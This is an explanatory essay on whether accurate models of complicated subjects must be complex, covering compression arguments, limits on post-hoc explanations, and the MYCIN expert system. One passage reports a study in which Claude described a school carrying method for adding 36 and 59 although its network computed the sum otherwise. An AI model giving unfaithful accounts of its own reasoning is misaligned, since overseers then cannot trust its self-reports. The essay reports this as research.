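# Whether expressive models must be complex explanations, and what interpretable-by-design methods change

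## What the question asks

Interpretability research in machine learning studies how people can understand what a predictive system computes. Many of the most accurate systems are neural networks whose inner workings nobody can read, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the way these systems are built, and expect that written rules, causal diagrams, ordinary programs or networks trained under special constraints could perform as well and be readable. Others think that any system that predicted a complicated subject such as human language equally well would be about as hard to read, because the difficulty comes from the subject and carries over to any representation of it. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a model and by an explanation.

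### Models, parameters and training

A model is a procedure, written or learned, that turns inputs into predictions or decisions. Imagine a bank that decides on loans with three lines:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment within the last 2 years, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the yearly repayments would exceed 30% of the applicant's income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The parameters of a model are the numbers that can change while its form stays the same. This model has two, the 2 and the 30. A banker might set them from experience. A program might also set them through a simple form of training, in which it tries different pairs of numbers on records of past loans and keeps the pair that would have made the fewest mistakes.

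A neural network has the same ingredients in much larger numbers. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it as a repeated composition of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs *x* by weights *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ that works roughly as a threshold:

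output = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. People choose the architecture, meaning the number of neurons, their arrangement and the function σ. Training sets the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. Training requires examples with known right answers and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. A common one is the squared loss, (*y* − *f*(*x*))², where *f*(*x*) is the network's prediction for the input *x* and *y* is the right answer. The learning algorithm starts from initial weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples. Researchers then test the trained network on examples they held back.

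Mistral Large 4, a general-purpose model for text and images from the French company Mistral (2026), has 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active at a time. Reading them all aloud at one per second would take about 33,000 years. Mistral publishes the weights, so the model is hard to understand because of its complexity, not because it is secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps private. Only the first is relevant to this question. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, made a comparison with gardening, in which a person can plant a tomato seed, water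 it and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

The architecture also limits what a model can learn. As Stein and Raidl explain, it defines a set of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training can only pick from that set. A model is expressive when the set includes many different and complicated relations between inputs and outputs. The loan rule is not expressive, because no choice of its two numbers can make a missed payment count against a low earner but not a high earner. Even a small network could represent that relation.

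Expressiveness is a property of a model's form, though, and a particular network may not use it. If all the weights of a huge network are zero, it gives the same output for every input, and one sentence explains it completely. The dispute is about models that need their expressiveness because their subject is complicated.

### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is a description from which a person can work out what a model does, or why it gave a certain output. It is complete if the person can recover all of the model's behaviour from it, and partial if it covers only some inputs, outputs or aspects of the behaviour. The loan rule is its own complete explanation. A network's full list of weights and operations also leaves nothing out, but it is hard to call that list an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer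 than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Training then produces millions of weights, all of which researchers can inspect. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

Partial explanations can be short. A circuit is the part of a neural network that carries out one task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit from a small language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) trained on Python code. The circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark by copying the type of mark that opened it. The description explains this task very well but almost nothing else in the network.

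Explanations can also be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that many papers conflate. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, and plausible if it convinces people. For *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside their language model Claude while it added 36 and 59. When they asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught at school, carrying the 1. Its answer was plausible but unfaithful, because the researchers found two parallel paths inside the network, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. The researchers' own account is partial, since they estimate that their method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts.

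An explanation can predict many of a model's outputs without being faithful to the model, so agreement in outputs is fairly weak evidence of faithfulness. Rudin gives an example. Suppose a model forecasts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Age and record both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that relies on race could reproduce many of the forecasts. It would then "explain" a prediction by race, which the first model never used.

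Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A more direct test is to delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. But every such test rests on assumptions, and the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem, with results that vary across tasks and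 models.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation that approximates a model loses information, so it must differ from the model on some inputs. A user needs to know whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs.

### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

A model is interpretable by design if people can read the model itself, without a second model to explain it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. A common example is the saliency map, which marks the regions of an image where a change would most affect a classifier's output. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps explaining the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. Such a map shows where the relevant information is in the image, but not what the network does with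 it.

The main argument for post-hoc methods, as Lipton (2018) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is that they don't require giving up any accuracy. Rudin replies that a post-hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. Rudin's argument is sound for explanations of the whole model. It has less force against a partial explanation, such as the account of the quotation marks, which nobody intends as a replacement for the model.

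Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of built-in interpretability need the same tests as any post-hoc method. For example, researchers at first read attention weights, which a network uses to emphasize some input words over others, as ready-made explanations. Later studies cast doubt on whether these weights reflect the reasons for the output.

### Three forms of transparency

People can mean different things when they say a model is readable, and Lipton distinguishes three forms of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that can be put into words. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the learning procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will converge to a single solution.

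A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the bank replaces its rule with a linear model, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the products and approves the loan if the total is high enough. With three facts, a clerk can do the sum on paper, each weight shows how strongly one fact counts, and the mathematics of the training is well understood. With 10,000 facts, the clerk can no longer follow the whole calculation, so the model loses simulatability, but each weight still has its meaning. If the bank's analysts replace the facts with elaborate combinations of them, chosen only because they predict repayment, the model loses decomposability too, although its training is still well understood.

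Decomposability can also mislead where it seems to hold. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. A reader who took the weight as vaccination's effect on risk could draw opposite conclusions from two reasonable models.

A model's family is a poor guide to whether anyone can read it. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree (a flowchart of questions) may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Readability also depends on the reader's purpose. An evenly branched tree of yes-or-no questions with 4,096 end points is too big to understand as a whole, but each applicant's decision depends on only twelve questions, so a clerk could check a single refusal in a minute.

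Neural networks do poorly on algorithmic transparency, even though their training code is short. People can read the code and still not know why the procedure works or whether it will work on a new problem. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the trained network encodes. They trace learning opacity to features of training such as its sensitivity to the initial weights, and suspect that some of it cannot be eliminated.

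### The two questions and the answers on offer

One question is whether an accurate model of a complicated subject must be a complicated explanation. Size alone does not make something complicated in this sense. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough never to lose one. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well, though people have long written instruction books for it.

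The other question is whether designing a model for readability avoids the problem. An answer about length does not settle this by itself, because a model might be unavoidably long but still ordered so that readers can find their way around it, as an encyclopedia is.

Researchers have given four main answers. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that the complexity comes from what is being modeled, so any model that predicted all human text as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 would be hard to read at first, whatever its form. Rudin holds that many tasks, including important decisions about people, need only simple models. Researchers at OpenAI are betting that developers can train large networks whose parts people can read one at a time. The fourth answer is to ask for less. Lillicrap and Kording would have people understand the learning procedure rather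 than the network it produces, and some writers on AI safety would settle for reading a system's goals without reading its knowledge of the world.

These answers draw on very different systems, from rule lists on a single page to language models. Four questions make the systems comparable:

1. What can a person read: the whole model, some part of it, or only the procedure that produced it?
2. How well does the model perform, next to less readable models on the same task?
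3. Is the reading faithful to what the model computes, and how did anyone check?
4. Who or what does the remaining work? The loan rule is short partly because somebody else has already decided what counts as income and collected the payment records. Lipton mentions a case in which linear models came close to a neural network's accuracy only after people had engineered the inputs by hand. Training procedures have a similar debt. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes how researchers can summarise a network compactly by its architecture, its objective and its learning algorithm, and then asks whether an account of vision must also carry along the whole of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many such networks train.

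## Why an accurate model of a complicated subject cannot be short

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered how to describe what makes two shapes look alike. He thought the simplest description of that relation might be the wiring of the brain's visual system. Describing what a simple machine does usually takes fewer words than describing how to build it. Von Neumann suspected that this stops being true for sufficiently complicated objects, which may be their own simplest descriptions.

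In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn makes a similar argument about language models. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines, then for curves, then for eyes and whole faces. People can write about anything that exists, used to exist or could never exist, so a model that predicts all human text needs representations of all of it. 1a3orn considers it obvious that no simpler model of any other kind could match GPT-4, but offers no proof.

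The essay also imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable. Johannes Kepler later found his laws in those tables. 1a3orn argues that inscrutability is a fact about the reader, and that patient study can remove it. But the comparison also raises a problem for the claim about text. Brahe's tables were long, yet a few short laws captured most of what was in them. Human text may also have short laws that nobody has found yet. To see what would rule that out, we can start with a subject that certainly has none.

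### A table of arbitrary facts

A hypothetical language has 1,000 nouns, and a coin toss decided whether each is masculine or feminine. A model of this subject takes a noun and returns its gender. Since each noun has two possible genders, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of genders.

Anyone can write down such a table in 1,000 bits (binary digits), one for each noun. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings shorter than 990 bits, and each string describes at most one table. So fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million has a description that saves more than 20. This is true of any format chosen before the coin tosses, because rules, diagrams, neural networks and English sentences can all be stored as strings of bits. If people chose the format afterwards, they could define the letter A to mean the whole table.

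Allowing mistakes changes the count. If the model may get up to 100 nouns wrong, a string that describes one table will also do for every table that differs from it in at most 100 places. The number of such tables is at most 2 to the power 1,000 × *H*(0.1), where *H* is the binary entropy of the error rate *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 10%, this gives

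*H*(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469

So one string can serve at most 2⁴⁶⁹ tables. Serving all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables takes at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 2⁴⁶⁹ = 2⁵³¹ different strings, and strings that numerous must be about 531 bits long. For an error rate of 25%, *H*(0.25) = 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.811, which leaves about 189 bits. The same formula, 1,000 × (1 − *H*(*p*)), gives the other rows:

| Nouns right | *H*(*p*) | Bits needed |
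| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 714 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 531 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 189 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 29 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |

The last few points of accuracy require by far the most bits. Going from 50% to 75% takes 189 bits, while going from 90% to 100% takes 469. A model can therefore be much shorter if some errors are acceptable. One way to get 90% right is to store 800 genders and guess the other 200, which takes 800 bits. Better codes get close to 531 bits, but no code does much better than that for more than a tiny share of the tables.

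Real languages are less arbitrary. German nouns with the suffix *-ung* are feminine, for example, so one line can replace thousands of entries. The counting argument shows that most conceivable tables have no short description, but not whether a particular subject is like the coin tosses, Brahe's tables or something in between.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Mathematicians measure the complexity of a single object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the string 01 repeated a million times. The result is two million characters long, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is tiny. A typical list of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits.

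The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program for an object by at most a constant. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the standard proof. Suppose the shortest program is in Python. In any other language, a programmer can write a Python interpreter and put the Python program after it, so switching languages adds at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object. That length is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but it could easily be far larger than a table of 1,000 bits.

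The complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. A file of weights only gives an upper limit. The huge network whose weights are all zero has almost no complexity, for instance. A program could also rebuild a trained network from the training code, the data and the random starting weights, so the network's complexity cannot be much greater than the length of all these together. (Some researchers hold that the training code is the thing to understand.)

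No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings and print the first one with a complexity of more than a billion bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. People can show that an object is simple by finding a short program for it. If they don't find one, they may have missed it, as astronomers before Kepler missed that planets move in ellipses.

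### How complex a general predictor must be

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a short program could predict nearly everything well. In his setting, a program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor reads the digits so far and guesses the next one. The predictor learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg puts no limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

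No predictor can learn every sequence. For any predictor, we can construct a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous digits, so the predictor is always wrong. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can generate it by running the predictor and flipping each guess, which takes only a few extra lines.

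Now suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It fails on the sequence made by flipping each of its own guesses, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n*. Since the sequence is at most a constant more complex than the predictor, the predictor's own complexity must be at least about *n*. Legg also shows that a complexity only slightly above *n* is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and copies the next digit from one whose output matches the digits so far. Nearly all of the predictor's length is a single stored number, the count of those programs that keep producing digits forever. Without that number, the predictor could wait endlessly for programs that have got stuck.

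This looks close to a proof of 1a3orn's claim, but it applies only to predictors that must handle every sequence up to a given complexity. Some complex sequences are easy to predict. If a sequence starts with a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever, a predictor that always answers 0 will learn it.

Legg limits his theorem further by proving that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence that a program can generate within a generous time limit of 2ⁿ steps for the first *n* digits. After reading *n* digits, this predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. The predictor is short but unusable, because by the hundredth digit this takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute. Human text is presumably not one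 of them, since people can type dozens of words per minute.

The small predictor is a learning procedure, though, not a small model of a complicated subject. To predict a complicated sequence, it has to search through the data to find a long program for that sequence. Legg's theorem is about the length of the learning procedure, but a person trying to read a trained network is looking at what the procedure found.

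Legg also shows that, in any consistent formal system, nobody can prove that a predictor learns all sequences up to a given complexity once that complexity passes some limit, even if the predictor does learn them. He puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. This result depends on the same sequences that are practically impossible to compute, so it gives little reason to think that real networks can't be analysed.

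### Explanations simpler than the model

Rao defines an explanation as a second function that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to understand. His "complexity gap theorem" is that an explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's complexity would be no higher than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption.

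All of this follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity and applies to the three-line loan rule as much as to the largest network. The theorem does not establish how often the explanation is wrong. An explanation that is wrong on one input in a trillion would satisfy the theorem and please most users. The theorem also does not show that any real network has high complexity.

A more useful idea in Rao's paper is the explanation error function, the smallest error that any explanation of up to *k* bits can reach. For a typical table of coin-tossed genders, the counting argument puts this error at 25% for about 189 bits, 10% for about 531, and zero only at about 1,000. The error falls much faster for a subject with strong patterns. People would like to know the shape of this curve for a language model, because if a ten-page explanation were right 99.9% of the time, the remaining gap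 would be unimportant for most purposes.

Rao calculates a length of explanation that is enough for any smooth model, meaning one whose output cannot change faster than some fixed rate. Suppose that each input lies between 0 and 1, that the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and that an error of 0.1 is acceptable. One can then divide the space of inputs into a grid and store the output at the centre of each cell. This takes 5 cells for one input, 729 for 3 inputs, and about 1.1 trillion for 10. Rao takes this growth as a reason why models with many inputs are so hard to explain, but the grid shows only that this many cells are enough, not that they are needed. A model that averages its 10 inputs is just as smooth, and one line describes it completely.

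### Prediction loss and the length of a complete explanation

Suzuki and Wang connect the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They conclude that four things cannot go together: a complex environment, a good model, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness of that explanation. They require a complete explanation to be more than a label that happens to be unique to the model. A fixed program must be able to work out from it the probabilities that the model gives to every output, to any precision. For an input *x* and a right answer *y*, their inequality is

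−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The terms are as follows:

- *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the prediction loss in bits. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives 1/1,024, the loss is 10 bits.
- *e* is a complete explanation of what the model does with the input *x*. Its length is |*e*| characters, each of which takes up to *L* bits to store (7 for plain English text).
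- The logarithm 2 log₂(*L*|*e*| + 1) is a small overhead for marking where the explanation ends.
- *C*(*y*|*x*) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *y* when given *x*. Averaged over the inputs and right answers that occur in practice, it measures how complex the environment is.
- *c* is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the answer.

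The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the model's probabilities for all possible answers and assign short codes to likely answers and long codes to unlikely ones. The code for the right answer then takes about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. Together, the explanation and the code form a program that produces *y* from *x*, so their combined length cannot be less than that of the shortest such program.

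The invented language shows how the terms trade off. Let the input be a request for the genders of all 1,000 nouns in order, so that there is one right answer with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. A model that guesses every gender has a loss of 1,000 bits, and the inequality allows its explanation to be almost empty. A model that gives the right list a probability of 1/2 has a loss of only 1 bit, so a complete explanation must take up nearly all of the 1,000 bits. In between, suppose a model is 90% sure of each gender and right about 900 of them. Its loss is 900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 = 469 bits, and the explanation needs about 531, as in the table. (With only 1,000 nouns, the constant *c* could hide all this. With a billion nouns it could not.)

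This result is stronger than Rao's because it starts from the subject and the model's performance instead of assuming that the model is complex. It also covers explanations of a network's inner workings, since Suzuki and Wang can treat the internal values as part of the output. But for several reasons, it implies less about actual language models than the paper's title suggests.

The inequality applies to one input at a time, so it gives only a weak bound when answers are short. If the input is a single noun and the answer is its gender, *C*(*y*|*x*) is never more than a few bits, yet the counting argument shows that a complete explanation of the whole model needs about 1,000 bits. Longer answers can raise the bound, but never much above the length of the answer itself, because a program can always just print the answer. For a chatbot that writes a page at a time, that limit is about a page.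 Getting a strong bound on an explanation of the whole chatbot requires treating a very long list of questions as a single input, as the noun example does, and then showing that the list of right answers is complex.

The answers must be predictable as well as complex. Suzuki and Wang point out that replacing complexity with entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer given the input, would make the inequality useless. No model's average loss can be lower than the entropy, so the loss term alone would satisfy the inequality, even with no explanation. If the nouns' genders changed at random every day, a model could do no better than guess, and one sentence would explain the model completely. Long explanations are necessary only when the subject contains a lot of arbitrary but stable detail that the model gets right. Human text contains such detail, including names, dates, irregular verbs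 and the plots of novels.

A complicated subject rules out a short, accurate model only if its complexity also affects predictions. Suzuki and Wang construct an enormously complex subject that a very short model predicts almost perfectly. They start with a simple probability distribution and move a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another that takes a very long program to describe. Stating the new distribution exactly requires that long program, but a model that ignores the change predicts almost as well. So von Neumann's suspicion about objects doesn't directly apply to models of them, because a subject may be its own simplest complete description and still have a short model that is good enough.

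Finally, nobody can compute the right-hand side, the average complexity of a real environment, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of doing so in practice. They think the environment of language models is complex because programs could not generate text well enough until large language models arrived. They call this a hypothesis and expect later experience to settle it. 1a3orn's argument has similar support. The mathematics shows what follows if human text is full of detail that has no shorter description. The evidence for that premise is decades of failed attempts to find a shorter description, which I find fairly convincing.

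### Length and readability

Suzuki and Wang assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember a limited amount, but they do not try to define interpretability further. A person reading day and night at 238 words per minute would read about 4 billion bits of English in a year. The record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. Even a language model with a billion parameters, small by the standards of 2026, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format.

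A short explanation can still be hard to understand. A compressed file is shorter than the manual it contains, but nobody can read it, because compression removes repetition and headings that help a reader. The shortest program for a model would probably be just as unreadable. Even with a model as plain as a decision tree, some simple questions can be hard to answer.

Suzuki and Wang also consider the objection that a long explanation might be readable if it is regular. They reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent, as a million repetitions of 01 can be replaced by a one-line program. If no short explanation exists, then no regular one does either. Their reply holds for repetitive text, but a text can be well organised without being repetitive. An encyclopedia has no short equivalent, yet a reader can understand the entry on Kepler without the other volumes.

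None of these theorems rules out a model like that. They set a minimum length for a complete explanation but leave open whether its parts make sense one at a time. The dictionary of the invented language needs 1,000 bits in any format, but each entry is easy to look up if they are in alphabetical order. A neural network trained on the same nouns might spread each noun's gender over thousands of weights, so that no weight means anything by itself. It would be as accurate as the dictionary but not readable. 1a3orn's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect any accurate model of human text to be long, but a weaker reason to expect all such models to be equally hard to read.

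### Whether partial explanations help

Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and leave the limits of such partial explanations to future work. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study a common kind, the post-hoc explanation of a single decision, in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The paper's newer title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, is more cautious.

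Suppose a bank's model gives each loan applicant a score between −1 and 1, and Ana receives 0.3. The bank explains that, for applicants similar to Ana, each extra €1,000 of income raises the score by 0.02 and each extra €1,000 of debt lowers it by 0.03. These rates of change form the gradient of the model at Ana's position. How much has Ana learned about the model?

Günther and colleagues begin with the set of models that the bank might be using, given what Ana already knows. Her score of 0.3 rules out every model that would have given her a different score. The explanation then rules out every remaining model that would have produced a different explanation for her. They call the explanation non-trivial if it rules out at least one of these remaining models. Some faithful explanations fail this test, such as the bank explaining the score by repeating that it is 0.3, which is true but teaches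 Ana nothing.

They set a higher standard for calling an explanation informative, which is that it must make the set of remaining models less flexible, as measured by its Rademacher complexity. This measures how well the set can match random labels. Each of *n* randomly chosen applicants gets a label of +1 or −1 by coin toss. For the model in the set whose scores best match these labels, each score is multiplied by the applicant's label, and the products are averaged. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this result over repeated draws of applicants and coin tosses. It is 0 for a set with only one model, because a fixed model matches random labels no better than chance, while it is close to 1 for a set of models that can fit any labels.

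If Ana knows that the bank uses a linear model, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. A linear model changes at the same rate everywhere, so her score and the gradient together determine the whole model. The set shrinks to one member and its Rademacher complexity drops to 0.

Now suppose she knows only that the score changes smoothly enough to have a gradient everywhere, which is true of many neural networks. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is then never informative. Take the model that gives Ana 0.3 and fits the random labels best. Its gradient at her position is probably wrong, but one can bend the model in a region around her, too small to include any of the *n* other applicants, until the gradient there matches the one the bank reported. The altered model agrees with the explanation and fits the labels exactly as well as before. Since this works for every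 choice of applicants and labels, the explanation leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. Ana has learned nothing about how the model treats other people, even those with almost the same finances.

Knowing that the model is nearly linear would not help her. Even scores that stay very close to a straight line can contain tiny, steep ripples, and the gradient at one point may reflect only a ripple. Günther and colleagues obtain similar negative results for other popular methods. Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would reverse the decision, are uninformative for differentiable models in general. SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the credit for the output, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size. So are anchors, simple rules that mostly pick out cases with the same decision.

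All of these methods become informative under stronger assumptions. Gradients are informative if the model is known to have no steep slopes or sharp bends, and counterfactuals are informative if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. SHAP and anchors are informative for shallow decision trees. The bank could also give Ana an explanation that it guarantees for every applicant in a region around her, not just for her. In each case she needs to know something about the model beyond the single explanation, and someone has to verify it. For a large network, proving such a guarantee may be harder than computing the explanation.

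The standard is strict because it allows for every model that Ana cannot rule out, however strange, even though training may rarely produce models with steep ripples. Still, there is some evidence that the ripples are a practical problem. Günther and colleagues cite studies of image classifiers in which the gradients of ordinary networks were often noisy and impossible to interpret, while people could frequently make sense of the gradients of networks trained to resist small changes in the input. The standard is also lenient, because it counts any explanation that reduces Rademacher complexity as informative, even one that is nearly useless.

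The results also apply only to explanations of individual decisions, computed from the model's outputs on inputs near the one being explained. They do not cover descriptions of a network's parts, such as the circuit for closing quotation marks, because readers can check these descriptions against the weights and test them on many inputs.

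## Hand-written rules in MYCIN, XCON and Cyc

In the 1970s, researchers began building models of expert knowledge that they hoped people could read one entry at a time, like a dictionary. They interviewed specialists, wrote what they learned as if-then rules, and had a program combine the rules to solve new problems. In these expert systems, the rules and facts are called the knowledge base, and the program that draws conclusions from them is called the inference engine.

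MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, had several hundred rules. XCON, which checked orders for a computer manufacturer, grew to more than 6,000. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, reached about 30 million statements. People could read any single rule in each system, but this helped them less than the builders had hoped.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Edward Shortliffe and others developed MYCIN in the mid-1970s to identify the cause of a patient's infection and recommend drugs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, use its Rule 009 as an example:

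- If the gram stain of the organism is negative, and
- the organism has the shape of a coccus,
- then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism is Neisseria.

The Gram stain is a dye test that divides most bacteria into two groups. Cocci are round bacteria. Neisseria is a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor. It measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if both conditions are definitely true, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When the conditions were uncertain, MYCIN took the least certain one and multiplied its certainty by the factor. Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain (1.0) but less sure of the shape (0.7). The rule then supports Neisseria with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a second rule supports Neisseria with 0.4, it closes 40% of the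 remaining distance to certainty:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.74

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it went through every rule with a conclusion about identity. If a condition in one of these rules was unknown, MYCIN made finding it a new goal, often with its own rules. When no rule could supply a fact, such as the result of the gram stain, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter it.

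### Answers to "why" and "how"

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY in response to any of its questions. In one consultation, a doctor did this when asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and MYCIN printed Rule 037 with the facts of the case filled in. The organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught it in hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brought up the rule one level higher, which used the family to work out the exact organism.

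The doctor could also type HOW and the number of a condition. For the organism's oxygen needs, MYCIN identified the rule it had used to infer them and gave the certainty factors. For the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

MYCIN's developers composed all its rules from 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template with blanks, so nobody had to write an English text for every rule. During each consultation, MYCIN also kept a tree of its goals, with every rule it had tried and the condition that had caused any rule to fail. When it had not reached a certain conclusion, it could therefore explain why by listing what had blocked the rules for that conclusion.

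There is more reason to call these explanations faithful than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, because they came from a record of the rules that produced the answer. But as Scott and colleagues describe, the explanation program could read the rules but not the code of the inference engine. Programmers had built their knowledge of the engine into the explanation program by hand, so a later change to the engine could have made the explanations wrong.

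### The comparison with physicians

In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN's advice on ten cases of meningitis. For each case, they collected treatment recommendations from MYCIN, five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a specialist in training, a resident and a medical student, and added the treatment the patient actually received. Eight outside specialists judged each recommendation without knowing who or what had produced it.

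Eight judges each assessed ten cases, so each source received 80 judgements. The judges found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two judgements out of 80, so the test is better evidence that MYCIN equalled the specialists than that it surpassed them. The test also covered only one disease and did not assess the explanations.

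Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a readable model must always perform worse. On a narrow medical task, a model made of rules that doctors could read did as well as the specialists. (It never entered routine clinical use, and its medical knowledge is now out of date.)

### The reasons that the rules left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay about why one of its simplest rules was so difficult to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). The rule prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Anybody can follow the rule, but it doesn't include the reason for it. MYCIN had no record that the drug binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, or that people do not want black teeth.

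The gap became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students with MYCIN's rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that the rules left out or left implicit. Support is the reason a rule is right. Structure is how findings and diseases relate to one another, for example which diseases are kinds of infection. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to investigate next.

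The rules often omitted the reasons behind them. Wallis and Shortliffe mention a rule for combining the drug carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another kind of antibiotic. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other against a serious infection. Wallis and Shortliffe attribute such omissions to efficiency, since experts know the mechanism and the program could work without it. But when Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often failed or answered slowly and tentatively.

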